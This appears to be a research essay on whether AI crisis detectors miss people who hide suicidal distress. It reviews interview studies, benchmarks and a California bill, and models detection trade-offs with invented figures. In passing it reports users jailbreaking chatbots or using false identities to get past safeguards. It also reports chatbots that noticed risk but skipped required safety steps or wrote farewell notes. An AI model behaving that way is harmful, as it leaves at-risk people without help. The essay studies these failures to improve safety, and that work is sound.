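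Users can also reject a referral without hiding anything. Siddals, Torous and Coxon (2024), in *It happened to be the perfect thing*, interviewed 19 people in eight countries who used chatbots for their mental health. Most said that safety measures had disrupted conversations that otherwise felt like a refuge. Anna, a 24-year-old in the Czech Republic, told a chatbot that she was depressed, and it kept advising her to speak to a professional. She replied that she was writing to it because she had called the local crisis line and it had not helped. The exchange repeated until she told the chatbot that it was better than a person because it listened, and asked it to continue.

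She told the chatbot that one source of help had already failed her, which gave it more information to use in its reply. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* examines how chatbots respond to answers like hers, including whether they suggest delaying any action or telling someone nearby. The paper uses simulated users, so it can't provide an estimate of how often real people decline openly instead of going quiet.

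It is harder to tell whether users who reword their prompts are masking distress. *The Typing Cure* (Song, Pendse and colleagues, 2024) reports that some participants carefully engineered their prompts or used jailbreaks (ways around a chatbot's safety limits) to discuss their mental health more deeply. They may have been masking distress to keep talking, but the study did not count these participants, and the workaround it describes in detail was used by a woman who wanted to discuss sexual content. People can also ask a chatbot to respond differently while being open about their distress. Another participant, Mina, changed her prompts because she disliked getting bullet points when she wanted to talk about her feelings.

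*AI and Suicide Prevention* (2026), a cross-sector primer, cites a clearer case from an autobiographical essay by the writer Django Ellenhorn. While having active suicidal thoughts, he used a false identity and purpose to get around a chatbot's safeguards. He masked his distress with a hypothetical framing to get information, not to prolong the conversation. His essay shows that masking happens outside the disputed facts of a lawsuit, but it describes only one man's experience.

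The best account of a user leaving things out comes from A.D., a 25-year-old American interviewed by Siddals and colleagues. A chatbot flagged one of his messages, and he could not understand why. He now avoids "those things", whether he likes it or not, because "it almost hurts more than it helps when it goes wrong". He was holding things back because of how he expected the chatbot to react. However, it is unclear from the published interview what the message was about or whether he was at risk, so he may not have been masking distress.

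Ashwini, who spoke to Song and colleagues, also held things back. She would tell ChatGPT that she felt overwhelmed but was reluctant to go into more personal matters. She worried that if she ever held a public position, someone might find her chat logs and stigmatise her for having harmed herself and told ChatGPT about it. This was not masking, because she wasn't trying to avoid a crisis intervention. A reliable way of deleting conversations might help her, but a gentler hotline message would not.

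U6, a woman in the study by Tang and colleagues, had used ChatGPT for mental health support and as a spiritual guide. After it refused her, she switched to Gemini, which could not go as deep as she wanted but gave her some guidance. Switching is not masking in itself, since someone who switches may be entirely open with the second chatbot. However, the second chatbot starts without the warning signs from conversations with the first. Starting a new conversation in the same product can have a similar effect. Gabriel, another of the people Song and colleagues interviewed, liked knowing that he could delete a conversation and begin again if he felt judged.

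Some people ended the conversation and went to sleep. One respondent in a study by Ajmani and colleagues was frustrated that the chatbot "mostly just kept telling me to call a helpline" and went to sleep without calling. Sixteen percent of all respondents went to sleep after their conversation. The researchers regard this as a sign that the immediate danger had eased, although it is less desirable than getting help.

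For others, stopping felt more like a loss. Li, an 18-year-old in the UK who spoke to Siddals and colleagues, said that being rejected after showing strong emotion felt like losing the "last chance to talk to people". Dayo told Song and colleagues that when she mentioned suicide, ChatGPT showed only an error, even after she refreshed the question, and she felt alone and unsupported. This happened with an early version of ChatGPT, and an error is much worse than a supportive reply with a phone number.

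A reader who commented on *Chatbots and Suicide* (2025), an article on the suicide prevention blog Speaking of Suicide, had stopped confiding in relatives after they called the police. The reader then turned to Gemini and received only a hotline message. The comment predates the changes Google announced in April 2026. A bereaved reader quoted in the article greatly valued being able to tell ChatGPT openly that she was suicidal without anyone calling the police or alerting others. She seems to have been open partly because she was confident that no one would intervene.

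### Complaints about rerouting

In late September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that a different model was answering some of their messages. The Decoder reported that OpenAI was extending its rerouting beyond acute distress. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, described a test covering "sensitive and emotional topics". He said that the system decided whether to switch models for each message, that switches were temporary, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if asked.

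Many subscribers were furious that they could not turn off this rerouting. One, quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers*, complained of "silent overrides" and "secret safety routers". According to The Decoder, others said harmless romantic language changed the replies, and felt that the system was treating ordinary storytelling as risky. Many wanted the older GPT-4o model back because they found it warmer than GPT-5.

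Much of this anger has little to do with masking. A subscriber who is annoyed that OpenAI overrides the choice of models they pay for has no distress to hide. The complaints from neurodivergent users and people under stress are more relevant. They had used ChatGPT to organise their thoughts and reflect on their experiences. Now sounding emotional could trigger a change of model, so someone who relied on the earlier tone could lose it by disclosing distress.

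The switch gave these users a motive to sound calmer, but their complaints are not evidence that they did so. ChatGPT did not announce the switch, so users who noticed a colder reply had to guess which message had caused it, much as TikTok creators guess which word has hurt a video.

### Who gives these accounts

People who post about a chatbot online are a poor sample of its users, because people are more likely to post about a bad experience than an uneventful one. Tang and colleagues had this problem when they collected examples for their survey. Their searches of Reddit and the news returned 2,791 results, but they could use only 11 news articles and seven social media posts. Most of the Reddit posts about being refused were about therapists, healthcare providers or crisis services, not chatbots. The usable examples were mostly negative, and the researchers warn that their study cannot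 measure how often refusals harm or help.

Surveys that do not start from complaints find fewer negative experiences. *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support* found that they were uncommon in both a student sample and a general one. In the survey by Ajmani and colleagues, 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. These samples are biased in the opposite direction from complaint-based ones, because people who gave up on chatbots after one bad reply are less likely to volunteer for a study about using them.

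Positive testimonials need the same caution as angry posts. Stacey Freedenthal, the clinical social worker who wrote *Chatbots and Suicide*, believes the people who have told her that a chatbot helped them. But she also mentions that a viral story about ChatGPT saving someone from a heart attack was a hoax written by ChatGPT.

Online complaints probably exaggerate how many users are angry about redirection, and they may undercount users who have learned to avoid it by masking their distress. A person who rewords a message and sees no crisis banner has nothing to complain about. That person may also not want to describe the experience publicly, especially where the company could read it.

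### No estimate of how common masking is

There appears to be no published estimate of how often chatbot users mask distress, and the available figures measure other things. The 13 users in the survey by Tang and colleagues had all met a refusal, whether or not they hid anything afterwards. OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. A.D. was one of 19 people interviewed by Siddals and colleagues, but his case should not be read as a rate of 5%, because such interviews are meant to find the range of experiences rather than how common each one is.

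Freedenthal suspects that people disclose suicidal thoughts to chatbots more often than to other people, but she says researchers still need to find out whether this is true. Even a high rate of disclosure would not rule out masking, because someone who discloses openly and receives a hotline message may say nothing the next time.

Companies cannot tell from chat logs alone how many users start hiding their distress after a chatbot redirects them. A user who mentions suicide, sees a crisis banner and never raises the subject again may have called a friend and felt better, gone to another chatbot, or started hiding the thoughts. The log looks the same in all three cases, so a company that treats silence as success will count some masking as recovery.

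Researchers could learn more about masking by asking at-risk chatbot users whether they had hidden anything, as Knorr and Ammerman asked participants in their phone study. Responses would need to be anonymous, and the sample would need to include people who had stopped using the chatbot. It would also help to separate people who began masking after a redirection from those who masked from the start because they expected one.

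These studies all predate OpenAI's trusted-contact alerts. Song et al. and Siddals et al. published their interviews in 2024, and the surveys by Ajmani, Tang and their colleagues date from the spring and summer of 2025. The users were therefore reacting to refusals, warnings and hotline numbers, not to a chatbot that might message a friend. Someone who was unbothered by a hotline number in 2025 might be much more guarded with ChatGPT now.

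## How well detectors recognise distress that is not stated openly

Researchers cannot tell from chat logs which users were hiding distress, but they can invent a user whom they know to be suicidal. They can then have this character state the risk plainly in one version of a conversation and only hint at it in another. Many tests include indirect messages, but few compare them directly with plain statements of the same risk.

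### The 2025 results

In 2025, Moore and colleagues ran the best-known early test, giving chatbots a message in which someone said they had just lost their job and then asked about bridges. Moen (2026) notes in *what ai chatbots get wrong in a crisis*, a round-up of published tests on an app maker's website, that GPT-4o responded with a list of bridges. Losing a job and asking about bridges are each common, but a friend would worry because the two came together. GPT-4o treated the question as an ordinary request for information.

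McBain and colleagues asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 30 questions about suicide, 100 times each. Experts had rated each question by how much an answer could help someone end their life. HealthDay's *Chatbots Give Users 'Inconsistent' Info on Suicide, Study Finds* (2025) reported that the chatbots generally answered the safest questions and avoided the most dangerous ones, but were inconsistent on those in between. One of these was what to recommend to someone having suicidal thoughts, which could come from a worried friend or from a person at risk using hypothetical framing.

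Caution did not solve the problem, because ChatGPT was reluctant even to suggest online resources for someone with suicidal thoughts, and a person who asked indirectly for help might have got none. However, McBain and colleagues rated how dangerous the questions were and did not compare open and indirect versions of the same person's distress.

*The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) compared explicit and implicit scenarios, though mainly to study delusions. Models did significantly worse on the implicit ones. They confirmed more delusions, helped with more harmful requests and offered fewer safety interventions.

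### Where 2026 models stand

Newer models respond much better when users state their distress openly. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, simulated more than 50,000 conversations between chatbots and users with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic gave it anonymised patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic. According to Axios' *Study: Chatbots are getting better at identifying suicide risk* (2026), leading models were far less likely than earlier ones to encourage suicide explicitly. Digital Trends' *AI chatbots are safer than before* reports that in obvious crises, chatbots such as ChatGPT now consistently direct users to friends, family or outside support.

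Most models were too willing to help with farewell notes and creative writing about suicide, even when the user's distress should have been apparent. In some replies, the model urged the user to seek support but also wrote the requested text. It had probably detected some sign of risk, but it treated the writing as a separate task.

Mpathic, a Seattle company that tests models for AI developers, reported a similar weakness in May 2026. Fifty licensed clinicians designed its 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reported that the six models tested mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when risk was subtle or built up over a long conversation. Mpathic's chief executive, Grin Lord, told GeekWire that most people do not state their risk directly but show it through their behaviour over time. Mpathic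 sells this kind of testing and benefits when it finds gaps, but Transluce's results were similar.

### One teenager, four answers

*SAFE-Teen* (Mock, Chen and colleagues, 2026) was designed to compare open and indirect disclosure. Clinicians wrote 106 scenarios about teenagers aged 13 to 17, and a language model played the teenager. When the chatbot asked about something the teenager had not yet shared, the researchers copied the conversation and continued each copy with a different answer, in which the teenager said it plainly, shared only some details, hinted at it or denied it. Other copies varied how the teenager reacted to an offer of help or a refusal.

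The researchers ran 32,555 conversations with 18 chatbots. In about half of them, a system prompt told the chatbot that the user was a teenager and instructed it to put safety first.

Without that prompt, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in 225 of 435 cases (52%). With it, the rate was still 52%, although failures on emotional dependence fell from 54% to 15%. An instruction to be careful seems to help chatbots avoid behaviour it names, such as encouraging dependence, more than it helps them notice hints.

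Mock and colleagues counted a chatbot as failing a scenario if it failed in any version, so the share of individual conversations that went wrong may be lower than 52%. The figure also doesn't prove that indirectness caused the failures. Chatbots failed to respond properly to self-harm in close to 75% of cases, which suggests that they often handled the subject badly however it came up.

The researchers also compared how much different kinds of behaviour changed the failure rate on five criteria. Declining help or challenging a limit changed the rate more than disclosing less did. But the criteria covered areas such as diagnosis, medication advice and emotional dependence, so the result does not show whether hints make suicide risk harder to spot.

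The clearest evidence comes from the reasoning that some chatbots write before they reply. An automated judge checked whether this reasoning treated an important detail as a safety concern. The reasoning did so in 89% of cases after a full disclosure, 79% after a partial one, and only 69% after teenagers' opening messages. For the opening messages, it left the detail out in just 1% of cases but mentioned it without connecting it to any risk in 30%, so most failures came from misjudging what the hint meant.

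Even when a chatbot noticed a risk, the reply could still fail.

| What the reasoning contained | Replies judged to have failed |
|---|---|
| Did not notice the risk | 66% |
| Noticed the risk but did not plan every required action | 58% |
| Noticed the risk but chose to skip or delay a required action | 68% |
| Noticed the risk and planned every required action | 14% |

When a chatbot chose to skip a step, it was almost always because the teenager had refused help. One chatbot reasoned that the user did not want to tell anyone, so it would not push resources. Another recognised that a teenager was still thinking about self-harm but decided not to ask about it. A chatbot could likewise suspect a problem and drop the subject when someone masks distress by playing it down.

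These percentages are approximate. Saved reasoning may omit part of what influenced the reply, and the cases in which a chatbot noticed the risk may have been easier ones. The judge that scored the replies matched the majority view of clinicians 91% of the time, but mostly on whether a criterion applied. Agreement on the quality of the reply was weaker, at 0.66 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The teenagers were simulated, and no real teenager checked how they sounded.

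### Why tests disagree

In October 2026, Nix (2026) wrote in TIME's *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis* that chatbots are good at spotting distress but frequently fail to refer users to help. Scale AI, which ran the research, recruited 19 clinicians and crisis counsellors to write 718 dialogues and tested 25 models. According to UA.News' summary of the TIME article, *Chatbots failed to direct people in crisis to help*, the models recognised distress but offered no useful resources in about 35% of the dialogues.

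Whether that 35% counts against a detector depends on what the test measures. A kind reply with no referral shows that the model recognised the distress, so Scale AI could credit the detection while criticising the response. Mock and colleagues scored the chatbot's response, so they could count a similar reply as a failure. The same replies could therefore score well for detection in Scale AI's test and poorly in Mock and colleagues' test.

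A companion chatbot evaluation from the same month has a different scoring problem. For *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) ran 960 simulated conversations with Character.AI, the companion app Replika and four general chatbots. Half of the simulated users had passive suicidal ideation and half had explicit plans. The table gives the share of conversations in which each chatbot fully recognised the risk.

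| Chatbot | Passive ideation | Explicit planning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 96.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 76.7% |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 70% |
| Character.AI (three characters) | 61.7–88.3% | 16.7–28.3% |

Most of these chatbots appeared to become worse at detecting risk as it became more obvious, but the scoring probably explains part of the drop. Liao and colleagues counted a risk as recognised only if the reply matched its seriousness, so a sympathetic answer that suits a passive wish to be dead may not count when someone has a plan. A conversation also could not score as fully recognised if the chatbot missed even one message about planning or acting, which would seldom affect the passive cases. The table compares levels of severity rather than open and indirect descriptions of the same risk.

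A chatbot that usually recognises risk can still behave harmfully. Grok recognised the risk in 85% of conversations overall, yet 82.5% of its conversations contained five or more instances of harmful behaviour. A company that reported only the recognition rate would mislead readers.

Experts also disagree about what a good reply to an indirect message looks like. For *VEILED-SH*, Tan, Chua and colleagues (2026) collected 10,003 prompts with indirect expressions of suicide, self-harm or distress, most of them based on posts from Singapore. Three peer supporters and three clinicians each labelled the same 30 cases for what the person meant, why they might have said it and how to respond. The overlap between two practitioners' labels averaged about 0.5, on a scale from 0 (no shared labels) to 1 (identical labels).

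The researchers then built six automated evaluators, each modelled on one practitioner. The same replies from GPT-5.6 Terra fully met the requirements of one peer supporter's evaluator 64.8% of the time and those of another's 90.5% of the time. Part of the gap came from some evaluators requiring more from a reply, but a developer could still get a much better result by consulting a different expert.

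Tests also differ in whether they include the whole product. Mock and colleagues tested the models through developer interfaces, where a crisis banner from a separate classifier would not normally appear. Liao and colleagues used the public apps. Either the model or the product's classifier can catch a hint that the other misses. Moen cites a test in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner for only 4 of 14 descriptions of people with suicidal ideation.

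### How detectors read indirect text

The simplest detector checks a message against a list of words. It takes little compute and behaves predictably, but it misses a message that mentions a lost job and some bridges because none of those words are on the list. Tan and colleagues used word patterns to find distressed posts, but they also ran classifiers on the full text and kept uncertain posts that contained no explicit self-harm terms. A word list alone would have discarded many of the indirect messages they wanted.

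A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled. It scores each new message, and the developer sets the score that triggers a flag. The classifier can learn that certain combinations of ordinary words often signal distress. However, it can only reproduce the judgements in its examples, and if it scores messages one at a time, it won't connect a job loss the user mentioned on Monday with a question they ask on Friday.

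A language model that reads the whole conversation can make that connection. It can also ask a question when a single message leaves the situation uncertain, which the experts who advised Tan and colleagues particularly stressed. But the reasoning collected by Mock and colleagues showed that a model may read the clue and still not treat it as a risk. They also cite research suggesting that detection of suicidal ideation may become less accurate as conversations get longer.

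Safety filters can stop a language model from detecting distress. When researchers at Emory University used Gemini 2.5 Pro to check 600 Reddit posts for crises, its content filter blocked 14 of them. Mock and colleagues had to use an older Claude model to examine the chatbots' reasoning because the newer one would not process it.

Memory can give a detector evidence from earlier conversations. As in the Raine case, how much this helps depends on what the system saved and whether the detector can use it.

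Most tests cannot measure how much memory helps, because each simulated user has no history with the chatbot. Stanford SPIRALS, a research project on delusions in chatbot conversations, found that GPT-4o behaved less harmfully when researchers replayed old transcripts than it had in the originals. Some improvement was likely because the researchers had deliberately chosen harmful conversations. They also suggest that the replays may have lacked system prompts, memory or other influences on the original replies. Memory may therefore make a chatbot's answers worse, even though it also gives the chatbot more evidence of risk.

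### A filter with 99% sensitivity

In *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025) tested a filter built by Verily, a health technology company that employs most of them. They used language models to write 1,800 messages, half of them about crises such as suicide, abuse and psychosis. Two clinicians labelled the messages, and the filter caught 99% of those they considered crises.

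The mix of messages made that result easier to achieve, because about 91% of the crisis messages stated the danger explicitly. The other 9% were ambiguous. About 8.6% contained slang or masked language, but some of these were also explicit. One writer, for example, used a coded word but disclosed the danger openly, saying the urge to "unalive" themselves was getting stronger.

Nelson and colleagues did not report a separate score for masked language, but their totals give a minimum. The dataset had about 77 masked messages, and the filter missed only 9 crisis messages of any kind. Even if all 9 were masked, the filter caught at least 88% of the masked messages. Coded words alone are therefore unlikely to get past a filter based on a language model. The same reasoning gives a similar minimum for the ambiguous messages, but language models wrote these to represent crises, so they may have been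 easier to recognise than what a frightened person would write.

OpenAI's general moderation model caught only 42% of the same crisis messages, but it was not designed to cover every type of crisis in the set. On 794 other messages labelled for suicide and self-harm, it caught 88%, compared with 98% for Verily's filter.

Verily's filter also raised more false alarms on the second set. It wrongly flagged about 14% of the messages that were not crises, compared with less than 1% in the original set. The original non-crisis messages covered subjects such as appointments, insurance and diet, which are easy to tell from a suicidal message. They included nothing like a novelist's draft, which a detector for masking has to distinguish from a suicidal message.

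### Indirect speech is not always masking

*CRADLE BENCH* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), the Emory study in which Gemini's filter blocked some posts, tested models on real Reddit posts. Four mental health professionals labelled the posts for seven types of crisis, including passive and active suicidal ideation, and noted whether each crisis was current or past. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro each found 87 to 88% of the correct labels in the 600 test posts. The three models voting together found 90%.

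These figures cover all the labels, so they don't measure sensitivity for suicide risk alone. A model that detected suicidal thoughts could also lose marks for labelling them active when the experts had labelled them passive. The experts rechecked 131 posts where their labels differed from those of GPT and Claude. This was a sensible way to catch mistakes, but it meant that labels were most likely to be revised where the models disagreed with a human.

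The labelling rules are a bigger problem for studying masking. The professionals labelled only a poster's own experiences, and only when there were clear indicators. If a poster described their own crisis as a friend's, the professionals would not label it as a crisis, so a model that correctly detected it could be marked wrong. The rule makes the labels more reliable, but it removes hypothetical framing from the test.

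Reddit is also a poor source of examples of people hiding distress from a chatbot. Someone who posts in a suicide support forum has gone there to talk about their distress, and may write far more openly than they would to a system that might alert a parent.

The prompts collected by Tan and colleagues contain more coded and guarded language. But, as with chat logs, readers cannot tell from the text alone why someone used a code. For the same reason, the researchers told their experts to label only what a message supported and not to infer a condition the writer had not expressed. They also rewrote many posts to look like chatbot messages or searches, and in a human check about 10% of the rewrites did not preserve the original severity.

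In the study by Mock and colleagues, the simulated teenagers who deny a risk when asked come closest to masking. The researchers know the denial is false, which no one could know from a Reddit post. But the simulated teenagers deny the risk because the script requires it. A real person who fears a call to their mother may change the subject early, test the chatbot with a milder statement or keep the conversation from reaching the question.

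None of these datasets is known to contain messages from people who said they had masked their distress from a chatbot. Until researchers collect such messages, a high score on indirect language is encouraging evidence that a detector can recognise hints and slang, but it does not measure how often the detector catches masked distress.

### The cost of a wider net

A developer can catch more masked distress by flagging weaker evidence. To illustrate the possible downside with invented numbers, suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations, each with a different person. Of these people, 1,500 are at risk, including 500 who are masking it. Specificity is the share of conversations without risk that the detector correctly does not flag.

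| | Narrow net | Wide net |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity to open cases | 90% | 90% |
| Sensitivity to masked cases | 20% | 60% |
| Specificity | 99.9% | 99% |
| Open cases found, out of 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| Masked cases found, out of 500 | 100 | 300 |
| False alarms, out of 998,500 | about 1,000 | about 10,000 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 50% | 11% |

Broader detection finds 200 more people and adds about 9,000 false alarms, or 45 for each extra person found. Spending five minutes on each extra false alarm would take staff about 750 hours.

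The invented total of 1,500 matches OpenAI's estimate of 0.15% of weekly users, but that estimate covers only explicit signs of risk. Nobody knows how many cases are masked, so the real trade-off can't be calculated.

Measured results suggest that the example may be too optimistic. Nelson and colleagues calculated that if 2% of messages were crises, about 72% of the Verily filter's flags would be correct. At 0.15%, the same method would give about 16%. With the filter's lower specificity on the second set of messages, a million conversations would produce about 140,000 false alarms. The researchers concluded that even the best detectors would produce too many false alarms to act entirely on their own, and recommended that people check the flags.

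Human review is slow and expensive, so when the evidence of distress is weak, a better first step is for the chatbot to ask how the person is doing. A novelist flagged by mistake can answer in a sentence and carry on, so 9,000 unnecessary questions would do far less harm than 9,000 unnecessary alerts to parents. Some people who are masking distress will still say they are fine.

Better evidence, such as an earlier disclosure saved in memory, can also improve the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms. With it, a detector could find some people who are masking distress without flagging every novelist who writes about distress.

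## Does a crisis detector miss the people who need it most?

Detectors miss some of the people who hide their distress. That would matter much more if those people were also the ones at greatest risk, and there is a simple argument that they are:

1. Some people at serious risk expect a crisis intervention to cost them something.
2. They respond by masking their distress.
3. Masking becomes more common as risk rises.
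4. Detectors do worse on masked distress than on open disclosure.
5. People at high risk are therefore over-represented among those the detector misses.

The conclusion follows if the detector recognises open disclosure equally well at every level of risk. Of the argument's premises, the claim that masking rises with risk has the weakest evidence.

### Do people at serious risk expect a cost?

Some people clearly mask their distress, including most of the therapy clients in Blanchard and Farber's study and about a fifth of the AI users Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed.

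Lawmakers have also considered interventions with an obvious downside for users. *AB 1988* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026) analyses a California bill that would require a companion chatbot to warn any user who expressed an intention or wish to harm themselves or someone else. If the user did so again within 72 hours, the chatbot would stop replying until a human moderator had reviewed the conversation. Depending on the company's policy, the moderator could then restore the conversation, cancel the account or notify the authorities.

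The warning would have to mention the possible pause, so users would know that repeating the statement could interrupt the conversation. The bill's supporters see the pause as a protection, and its text cites crisis counselling research on pauses that reduce emotional intensity and impulsivity. A pause might well calm the users who trigger it, but others might learn to avoid making such statements.

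The technology trade association CCIA (2026) objected that human review could endanger the privacy of people discussing sensitive topics, and that the bill could apply to speech unrelated to a crisis. CCIA represents an industry that would have to comply, but users are the ones who would lose privacy. GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, showed that by early July 2026 the bill had passed the Assembly and was in a Senate committee. The bill's author had cancelled three hearings there in June.

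Most people seem to want chatbots to suggest help, which counts against the premise that people mask distress to avoid it. In a survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants endorsed suggestions of professional or crisis support more strongly than any other chatbot behaviour they had experienced. But they rated transparency about the limits of privacy as slightly more important than crisis detection, perhaps because people can want a chatbot to notice their distress and still worry about who else will find out.

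### Does expecting a cost lead to masking?

The best evidence that a crisis detector misses the people who need it most comes from Knorr and Ammerman's phone study. In it, 59% of the participants who remembered having suicidal thoughts during a survey had hidden or understated them at least once. The only evidence from chatbots is a few individual accounts.

Instead of masking their distress, people who dislike an intervention can refuse a referral openly, as Anna did, or put up with the banner and keep talking.

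Another objection is that many people would hide their distress out of shame, habit or self-reliance even if the chatbot never intervened. A detector may miss them just as easily, so people at high risk could be over-represented among those it misses even if crisis interventions had no effect on anyone's honesty.

Fixing the problem still depends on why people hide their distress. Suppose 150 people at high risk disguise their distress, 50 of them because they expect an intervention. Removing the intervention might lead those 50 to speak openly, but the other 100 would continue to hide their distress.

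### Does masking rise with risk?

Help negation, the tendency of people with more severe suicidal thoughts to seek less help, suggests that a crisis detector might miss the people who need it most. AI users at higher risk were also less interested in crisis resources and handoffs, and Instagram posts under respelled hashtags mentioned suicide more often than posts under the original spellings.

None of this measures masking from a chatbot, and people can be reluctant to accept help without hiding that they need it. The simulated users in *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* state their suicidal thoughts in the first message and then repeatedly refuse referrals. A real person who did the same would be extremely unwilling to seek help, but a detector would easily identify them.

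Surveys of disclosure to other people mostly point the other way, though they cannot settle the matter either.

People in acute crisis may also lack the concentration to disguise their distress by inventing a character and keeping the story consistent. The findings in AB 1988 describe such moments as times of "acute emotional distress, cognitive narrowing, rumination, and hyperfocus". Cognitive narrowing means that a person's attention shrinks to a few thoughts. Legislators wrote the bill's description to justify a pause, and it is not evidence about how people write to chatbots, but it fits the patients in Washington State who described unplanned attempts.

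Other forms of masking take almost no effort, such as typing "I'm fine" or leaving suicide out of a message. The person may also have decided weeks earlier never to mention suicide to a chatbot. Masking could therefore increase as a person's risk grows over several months, then fall in the worst hour, when they write whatever they are thinking or stop using the chatbot.

### Do detectors do worse on masked distress?

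Recent models rarely miss an open disclosure. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* tested 17 chatbots in September 2026 with open disclosures at three levels of severity. The first reply included a referral in 2,542 of 2,550 conversations (99.7%). The models were tested without the extra instructions and safety layers of a consumer app, and the result does not measure how sensitive the systems behind parental alerts are.

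Models do less well with hints. When Mock and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated teenagers, the chatbots failed to respond properly to indirect suicide risk in about half of cases. The two studies scored replies differently, so comparing their results doesn't show how large the gap is, but there very likely is one.

The share of masked distress that a detector misses probably depends on how people mask it. For example, a detector might find 90% of the people who use coded words but only 2.5% of those who understate or omit their distress. If one person in five uses coded words, its average sensitivity is 20%. Teaching it every coded word would raise that average to only 22%.

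### A simple model

The argument can be written as a formula for the share of at-risk people whom a detector finds:

detection rate = (1 − m) × s_open + m × s_masked

Here m is the masking rate, the share of at-risk people who mask their distress. The detector's sensitivity is s_open for people who disclose openly and s_masked for people who mask. The formula adds up the people found in each group.

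The following numbers are invented. A service has 300 users at high risk of suicide and 1,200 at lower risk. Its detector finds 90% of those who disclose openly and 20% of those who mask their distress. Half of the high-risk users and a tenth of the lower-risk users mask.

| | High risk | Lower risk | All at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 300 | 1,200 | 1,500 |
| Masking rate | 50% | 10% | 18% |
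| Detection rate | 55% | 83% | 77% |
| Detected | 165 | 996 | 1,161 |
| Missed | 135 | 204 | 339 |

For the high-risk group, 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.55, and 55% of 300 is 165. High-risk users are 20% of everyone at risk but 40% of the people the detector misses.

The company could not discover this from its overall detection rate. In each row below, 270 users mask their distress and the detector finds 1,161 people. The rows differ only in how many of those 270 users belong to each group.

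| Masking rate, high risk / lower risk | Detected in total | High-risk users missed | High-risk share of those missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% / 10% | 1,161 | 135 | 40% |
| 18% / 18% | 1,161 | 68 | 20% |
| 10% / 20% | 1,161 | 51 | 15% |

If users at high risk and users at lower risk mask their distress equally often, the detector misses the same share of each group, however badly it reads masked text. If lower-risk users mask more, perhaps because they think a crisis banner would be an overreaction, the detector catches a larger share of the people at high risk. The argument that a detector misses the people who need it most therefore depends on whether masking rises with risk.

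To account for the objection about acute crises in the model, suppose 100 of the 300 high-risk users are in an acute crisis and only 10% of them mask, while half of the other 200 still do. The detector then finds 193 high-risk users instead of 165. High-risk users still make up 34% of the users it misses, so the objection weakens the conclusion but doesn't overturn it.

High-risk users might not be over-represented among the people a detector misses if lower-risk users use vaguer language even when being open. If the detector recognised 99% of open disclosures from high-risk users but only 60% from lower-risk users, it would find about 60% of the high-risk group and 56% of the lower-risk group. The near-perfect results across levels of severity in the September 2026 test make such a large difference in recognition unlikely for recent models, at least when the user states the risk in a single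 sentence.

### When does the detector miss most high-risk users?

The claim that a crisis detector misses the people who need it most can mean that high-risk users are over-represented among the people it misses, or that it misses most high-risk users. Even in the first example, which assumes a lot of masking, the detector finds 55% of high-risk users.

With the same sensitivities, the detection rate is 0.9 − 0.7m, where m is the share of high-risk users who mask. The detector therefore misses most high-risk users only if more than 4/7 of them (about 57%) mask.

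Knorr and Ammerman's 59% isn't directly comparable with that threshold, because it counts people who hid their thoughts at least once in a month of up to 90 surveys. Many of them may have answered honestly most of the time, so the share hiding their thoughts on any one occasion was probably much lower. A detector also has a chance to find someone who masks their distress one day but discloses it the next.

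The formula ignores these repeated chances. If a detector had an independent 20% chance of recognising a masked user in each of five conversations, it would find 67% of them at least once. The real figure would probably be lower, because someone whose disguise worked once is likely to use it again. Classing each person as either open or masked also doesn't fit a case like Adam Raine's, in which only one request appears to have been disguised.

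People who mask their distress from a crisis detector may still benefit from an ordinary supportive conversation with a chatbot. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, participants whose chatbot had helped them organise their thoughts were more likely to report having delayed acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, and no other chatbot behaviour had a stronger link to delay. Suggesting professional or crisis support had no detectable link to it. These are correlations, and only 98 people answered the question about delay. People who mask also lose any intervention that depends on detection, including an alert that might have prompted a friend to visit.

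### How better detection can lead to more masking

So far we have treated the masking rate as fixed, but users may mask more or less when the detector changes.

Suppose the company raises its detector's sensitivity to open disclosure from 90% to 99%, the share of high-risk users who mask rises from 50% to 70%, and nothing else changes.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk users detected, out of 300 | 165 | 131 |
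| Lower-risk users detected, out of 1,200 | 996 | 1,093 |
| Overall detection rate | 77% | 82% |
| High-risk share of those missed | 40% | 61% |

The company would report progress even though its detector would find 34 fewer high-risk people than before. The improved detector would start to find fewer high-risk users than the old one once the masking rate passed about 56%, a rise of less than 20 points.

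More people might mask because a more sensitive detector makes open disclosure more likely to bring an intervention. A person who weighed the options coolly would mask if

(chance of a flag if open − chance of a flag if masked) × disclosure cost > cost of masking.

Masking has downsides, such as getting a less useful answer or feeling unable to speak freely. Suppose someone rates the disclosure cost at 10 and the downsides of masking at 7.5 on the same scale. With the old detector, masking lowers their expected disclosure cost by (0.9 − 0.2) × 10 = 7, which is less than 7.5, so they speak openly. With the new one, the reduction is 7.9, so they mask. If the disclosure cost then fell to 9, the reduction would be about 7.1 and they would speak openly again.

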